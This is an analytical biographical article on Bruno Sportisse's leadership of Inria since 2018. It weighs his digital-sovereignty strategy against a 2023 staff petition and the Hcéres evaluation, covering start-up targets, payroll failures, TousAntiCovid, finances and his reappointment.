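In 2018 four French ministers asked Sportisse to propose how to design and set up a European agency for breakthrough innovation. They were Bruno Le Maire (economy), Florence Parly (defence), Frédérique Vidal (research) and Mounir Mahjoubi (digital affairs). Breakthrough innovation means technology that could create or transform a market but is often too risky for ordinary investors. President Emmanuel Macron had called for such an agency in a speech at the Sorbonne in September 2017. The usual model was DARPA, the American defence research agency, which probably explains why the defence minister was involved.

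The mission was French, but ERCIM News says that the ministers wanted the agency designed in conjunction with the European Innovation Council, which the EU was preparing for its next research programme. The council began as a pilot, and the EU launched the permanent version in 2021. Artefact says that Sportisse "participated in the design" of the council. The mission makes this credible, but none of the biographies reports what he recommended, so they don't show whether any feature of the council came from him.

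He had at most six months to do this work before he took over Inria. On 21 June 2018, six days before his appointment, the French government (2018) published an innovation plan that covered breakthrough innovation and its European dimension.

Artefact says Sportisse sat on the European Innovation Council's board from 2019 to 2023. The council lists him as a member of both its pilot's advisory board and the later board, so these dates probably cover both. He was running Inria at the time, and its researchers and spin-offs could apply to the council for money. The conflict of interest is limited because the board advises the European Commission on strategy and does not choose which projects to fund.

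## Leading Inria since 2018: the programme, the staff petition and the reappointment

When Sportisse took over in June 2018, Inria had gone five months without a permanent head. According to WebTimeMedias, he promised to increase the impact of Inria's research, to continue his predecessor Antoine Petit's drive to create start-ups, and to take on the institute's new job of running the national research plan for artificial intelligence. Petit praised the appointment in the newspaper *Les Echos*.

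Inria and the state then agreed a contract of objectives for 2019–2023. Frédérique Vidal, the research minister, and Cédric O, the junior minister for digital affairs, signed it on 18 February 2020. It committed Inria to helping the big research universities develop and to building French leadership in digital science, technology and industry, an aim that caused most of the later trouble.

### The argument for digital sovereignty

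In March 2021 Sportisse explained the thinking behind the contract to members of parliament studying digital sovereignty. In the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition ouverte à la presse, de M. Bruno Sportisse* (2021), he defines sovereignty as control over the framework in which digital society develops, including its values and technical standards. He put it more simply in an interview the same year, the Conseil national du numérique's *Reprendre en main notre destin numérique*, saying that people should understand what is going on when they use digital technology and have a choice about it, both as individuals and as a country.

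He argued that laws alone cannot achieve this. The EU's data-protection law does little unless a regulator can check what companies do with personal data, which requires technology. Similarly, when diagnostic software may take over part of a doctor's job is a political question, but nobody can answer it well without understanding the algorithms.

Sportisse cared most about technologies that other software depends on, such as operating systems, web standards and toolkits for building AI. Many of these toolkits are free, but whoever leads a toolkit's development can steer the programmers, courses and companies that grow up around it. Facebook had this position with PyTorch and Google with TensorFlow. France had scikit-learn, which came from Inria, and Sportisse wanted to keep supporting it. He also chaired the European branch of W3C, the body that sets standards for the web.

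Sportisse argued that a research institute should do this work because the research has to exist before the state needs it. Without earlier work on protocols, he said, France could not have built a contact-tracing app in 2020. Inria could also supply expertise that a ministry or regulator lacked. In its Regalia project, for example, it was building tools to help the state examine the algorithms of online platforms. Sportisse thought researchers achieved far more through projects like this than by complaining in newspaper articles.

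Sportisse argued that a country that wants its own technology needs its own start-ups, because the largest technology companies draw tools, staff and new products from the young firms around them. He favoured state programmes over separate calls for funding because such calls encourage researchers to chase money, while a shared roadmap commits them to delivering something within a few years. His example was quantum computing, where France and Europe had to stay in the race to develop security tools that would still work once quantum computers existed.

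All this takes trained people, so Inria also started Chiche!, a programme that aims to bring a scientist into every class in the first year of the *lycée*. Sportisse was not particularly worried about researchers leaving for companies, as long as enough new ones kept arriving.

The argument is convincing on expertise, since a state can't regulate technology that nobody in government understands. It is less useful for deciding which projects an institute should turn down, because almost any digital project can count as supporting sovereignty. Scikit-learn is also an awkward example because its first public release was in 2010, eight years before Sportisse took over. It supports the case for good research at least as much as the case for a state strategy.

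### The petition

By 13 February 2023, 635 people who worked for Inria or in one of its joint teams had signed the SNCS petition *Sauver l'INRIA !* (2023) ("Save Inria!"). They declared that trust between the staff and the CEO had broken down for good and asked the supervising ministers to step in.

The signatories made up about 13% of the people who contributed to Inria's work at the end of 2022. Support was much stronger among senior scientists, with 33% of Inria's permanent researchers in research teams and 30% of project-team leaders signing, according to the petition's own breakdown. Twenty-two signatories held or had held senior posts at Inria, such as director of a centre or chair of the Evaluation Committee. Permanent researchers who didn't sign did not necessarily support Sportisse, because the petition printed every name and some may not have wanted theirs listed.

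Some of the people behind Inria's best-known software signed the petition, wanting ministers to end Sportisse's way of running the institute. Gaël Varoquaux helped create scikit-learn, Xavier Leroy is the main author of the programming language OCaml, and Gérard Huet started the proof-checking program Coq. When Hcéres evaluated Inria later that year, its experts singled out these three programs as major contributions.

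Management gave its own account in a self-assessment delivered to Hcéres in May 2023. It addresses many of the same issues as the petition, though it was not written as a reply. It begins with the institute's weak state in 2018, when the number of employees had fallen by 9% in four years. Under a programme called Opt'in, which aimed to cut support staff, 103 engineers and technicians had left between 2016 and 2018. Sportisse abandoned that approach, and Inria hired 113 engineers and technicians over the next four years. The signatories had anticipated this defence and argued that management could no longer blame its predecessors.

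### Research and the "armed wing" of the state

The petition's first complaint was that Sportisse presented Inria as *le bras armé de l'État*, the armed wing of the state, with digital sovereignty as its main task. He had used the phrase at the Assemblée nationale, where he said the contract presented Inria this way. The passage he then quoted from the contract calls Inria a "tool" of sovereignty, a less military term for much the same role.

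According to the signatories, "research" had become a shameful word that management wanted to remove from the front of every centre, and the new website made the research teams hard to find. They also accused management of neglecting hardware, software engineering, networks and distributed systems. Their main example was Delys, a team that management closed despite an excellent scientific review. They said management had not consulted the team's other parent institutions or Inria's internal bodies. The Hcéres experts mention new teams and partnerships on operating systems but do not discuss Delys.

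The critics had some support in the decree that defined Inria's tasks. It started with research and, from 2014, included expert help for public policy, but it did not mention sovereignty. The experts recommended updating the decree. However, Sportisse was reviving an old idea, since technological independence was one of Inria's founding aims.

The scientific results are mixed. Inria recruited 182 young permanent researchers in 2018–2022, against 99 in the previous five years. Hcéres found that its papers in computer science and AI had about 1.1 times the world average number of citations in 2017–2020. This was the highest figure for any French institution, but Stanford, Oxford and MIT were all above 2.

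Inria's researchers, however, won fewer grants from the European Research Council, which funds ambitious basic research. They won 27 in the four years from 2014 to 2017 and only 16 in the next five. France as a whole also did worse in these fields, so the new strategy may not be the cause. But applications from Inria fell too, from 147 to 117, and the experts wanted a thorough look at why. They also said, in a milder version of the signatories' criticism, that the contract's two big objectives had sometimes made people forget that its first priority was scientific impact.

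### A hundred start-up projects

The signatories accused Sportisse of setting an absurd target of 100 start-up projects a year, then congratulating himself on reaching 100 in three years. The target he gave the Assemblée nationale in 2021 was to support 100 projects a year from 2023. If he had never set an earlier start date, the petition appeared only six weeks into the first year the target applied.

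Inria was still far from its target. Hcéres counted 103 projects that Inria Startup Studio, the institute's support programme, had helped between September 2019 and December 2022. This is about 31 a year, so the studio would have had to triple its pace immediately. The projects it takes on are also not yet companies, as the studio pays founders and hosts them for a year while they prepare to start one.

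The signatories' more serious complaint was that many projects had nothing to do with Inria's research and that some seemed to have no scientific content. Management had deliberately sought a wide range of projects. An earlier Hcéres evaluation, in 2019, had advised Inria to take projects from its partners and to accept being less selective. Neither side says how many projects grew out of Inria's research, so it is hard to know how far the complaint is justified.

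The signatories also found the programme's cost opaque. The experts liked the studio's professionalism but noted that it had failed to raise enough money to expand, and they doubted it could continue without proper funding.

### Peer review and the Evaluation Committee

The signatories said that attacks on the Evaluation Committee, half of whose members are elected by staff, were multiplying. Relations with management had become so bad that the committee could not publish the minutes of their latest meeting.

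Sportisse had also decided to launch an inquiry into conflicts of interest. An ethics council issued an opinion on it, and the council's chair wrote a letter contradicting what Sportisse had said about it. The signatories concluded that the inquiry was a serious attempt to destabilise the Evaluation Committee.

The subject of the inquiry was reasonable, because reviewers in a specialised field often know the people they judge, and the Hcéres experts encouraged Inria to keep working on the impartiality of its promotions and evaluations. This doesn't answer the complaint about how Sportisse went about it, and the experts did not take a side in that dispute.

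They did approve of the way Inria reviews its project-teams. The institute introduced a more thorough process in 2021, and by the end of 2023 three-quarters of the outside reviewers had come from abroad. But according to the petition, more than a hundred international reviewers from the first two rounds were still waiting for their fees.

### The new management software

The late fees were part of a wider breakdown in administration. Around the start of 2022, Inria moved its payroll and accounts to a new system called Eksaé. The signatories said management launched it before it was ready, forcing staff to enter the same information several times. They also said management took nine months to acknowledge the problem.

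Employees and doctoral students waited months to be reimbursed for travel expenses, sometimes thousands of euros. Payslips stopped for five months. Some people on fixed-term contracts left without the certificate they needed to claim unemployment benefit and went months without the money.

The Hcéres experts accepted that Inria had to replace its obsolete payroll system. They were pleased that the new one, Eksaé, was working by the time of their visit, after a year they called "complex", 2022. But the old system's obsolescence doesn't explain why Inria switched too early. The failure was especially embarrassing because Inria's contract with the state said it should aim to become the model for digital transformation among public bodies.

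### TousAntiCovid

In April 2020 the prime minister asked Inria to lead work on a contact-tracing app, first called StopCovid and later TousAntiCovid. Such apps use Bluetooth to record which phones have been close together, so they can warn people who were near someone who later tests positive. Inria's partners included Orange, Capgemini, Dassault Systèmes and the national cybersecurity agency. Unlike some other European countries, France decided not to build on the tools Apple and Google offered.

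Sportisse told the Assemblée nationale that the app was sovereignty in practice, because it let France set its own terms for using such a tool. The underlying protocols came from joint work with the German research organisation Fraunhofer, but Germany chose a different solution. Philippe Latombe, the member of parliament who led the hearing, asked why France had failed to persuade any neighbouring countries to join it. Sportisse cited the pressure of the crisis and said it was not for him to comment on other countries' decisions.

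The signatories objected on scientific grounds. They said Inria should have studied whether contact tracing by phone worked and whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Instead it reported the number of downloads and alerts, without checking that the alerts reached people who were at risk, and refused to publish the other data it had. The Hcéres experts wrote that the app had helped the authorities manage the epidemic, but they gave no measure of its effect. Inria clearly brought public and private partners together and delivered an app in an emergency. That does not show whether the app prevented many infections, which Inria's many applied mathematicians were well placed to study.

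### Finances

The petition's signatories gave forecasts of deficits of €24 million in 2022 and €27 million in 2023. They said Inria's income had risen by 13% between 2018 and 2022, or 4% after inflation, while the number of employees had risen by 27%. They also quoted Sportisse as admitting in late 2022 that the budget policy was not sustainable.

The 27% growth in employee numbers implies that Inria started with about 2,200 employees. The government audit of early 2018 gave 2,400, which would make the growth 17%. Staff numbers had been falling, so the audit may have used an older count. On either figure, the number of employees grew faster than income.

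The deficits are harder to check. The 2022 forecast assumed income of €270 million and spending of €294 million. Hcéres puts Inria's actual budget that year at €260 million. If this means spending, it was €34 million below the forecast, and Inria would have had a surplus of €10 million if the expected income arrived. That income is doubtful, because the signatories said that management had badly overestimated Inria's income. The 2023 forecast looks optimistic too, since it assumed that income would grow by almost 14% in one year, about as much as in the previous four years together.

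The Hcéres experts agreed with the critics on the larger point, concluding that Inria's finances were not secure. The institute had funded its growth partly with temporary money from national investment programmes and partly from its reserves, which it had gradually used up. In the initial budget for 2023, the payroll for posts under the state's staffing limit took almost 90% of the state's core grant.

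The signatories had accused management of betting that the state would eventually have to pay. The experts' advice made that somewhat more likely, since they asked the state to commit to several years of funding. They also told Inria to prepare for different levels of income and to consider scaling back some of its plans.

### The reappointment and the evaluation

Sportisse's first term apparently ran for the usual five years, so no decision was due in 2022. The signatories expected ministers to choose the next head early in 2023, but his second term did not begin until that August. It runs until 2028, and he was still in the post in 2026.

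Ministers decided on the reappointment before they could read the outside evaluation. In June 2023, Hcéres announced in *Jean Chambaz président du comité d'experts chargé de l'évaluation d'Inria* (2023) that Chambaz would chair the expert committee because Luc Julia, Renault's chief scientist, had asked to give up the role. The notice gives no reason for Julia's request and still lists him as an ordinary member, but the final report does not list him. The committee visited Inria in October, two months after the reappointment, and Hcéres published the report on 7 March 2024.

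Ministers had the petition but still kept Sportisse. They may have thought the complaints were exaggerated, or that the strategy was worth the trouble it caused. The second view would be close to that of the experts, who called Inria's record impressive and wanted the next contract to continue the strategy. The experts also listed distrust among part of the staff as one of the institute's weaknesses, and said management had made so many changes so quickly that it had no time to adjust them.

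The experts held 47 interviews, including some with staff representatives, but many of their figures come from management's self-assessment. Their criticisms of the finances and the pace of change are therefore stronger evidence than their praise.

### National programmes and the CNRS

The state kept giving Inria national responsibilities. Inria at first ran the national AI research plan alone, but it shares the leadership of the programme that followed with the CNRS and the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energy commission. In April 2023 the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, called for changes in how the three institutions ran that programme, including a bigger role for universities. By then Inria also shared the leadership of national programmes on cybersecurity, quantum technology, cloud computing and digital health, among others.

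Representatives of the universities and of most other research bodies told the Hcéres experts that Inria had helped bring French research together. The CNRS's representatives disagreed. Petit had left Inria to run the CNRS. They had doubts about how Inria managed national programmes and said its agreements with universities had disrupted the running of joint laboratories. The experts thought the CNRS was claiming too much of basic research for itself. They warned the state that the conflict could endanger Inria's strategy if left unresolved.

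The conflict matters more now that Inria is the "programme agency" for digital technology, its newest role, which the state was already planning at the time of the evaluation. Such an agency helps plan and coordinate national research across institutions. The CNRS has about as many researchers in Inria's fields as Inria does, so Sportisse now has to coordinate the work of an institution that has openly questioned whether Inria coordinates research well.
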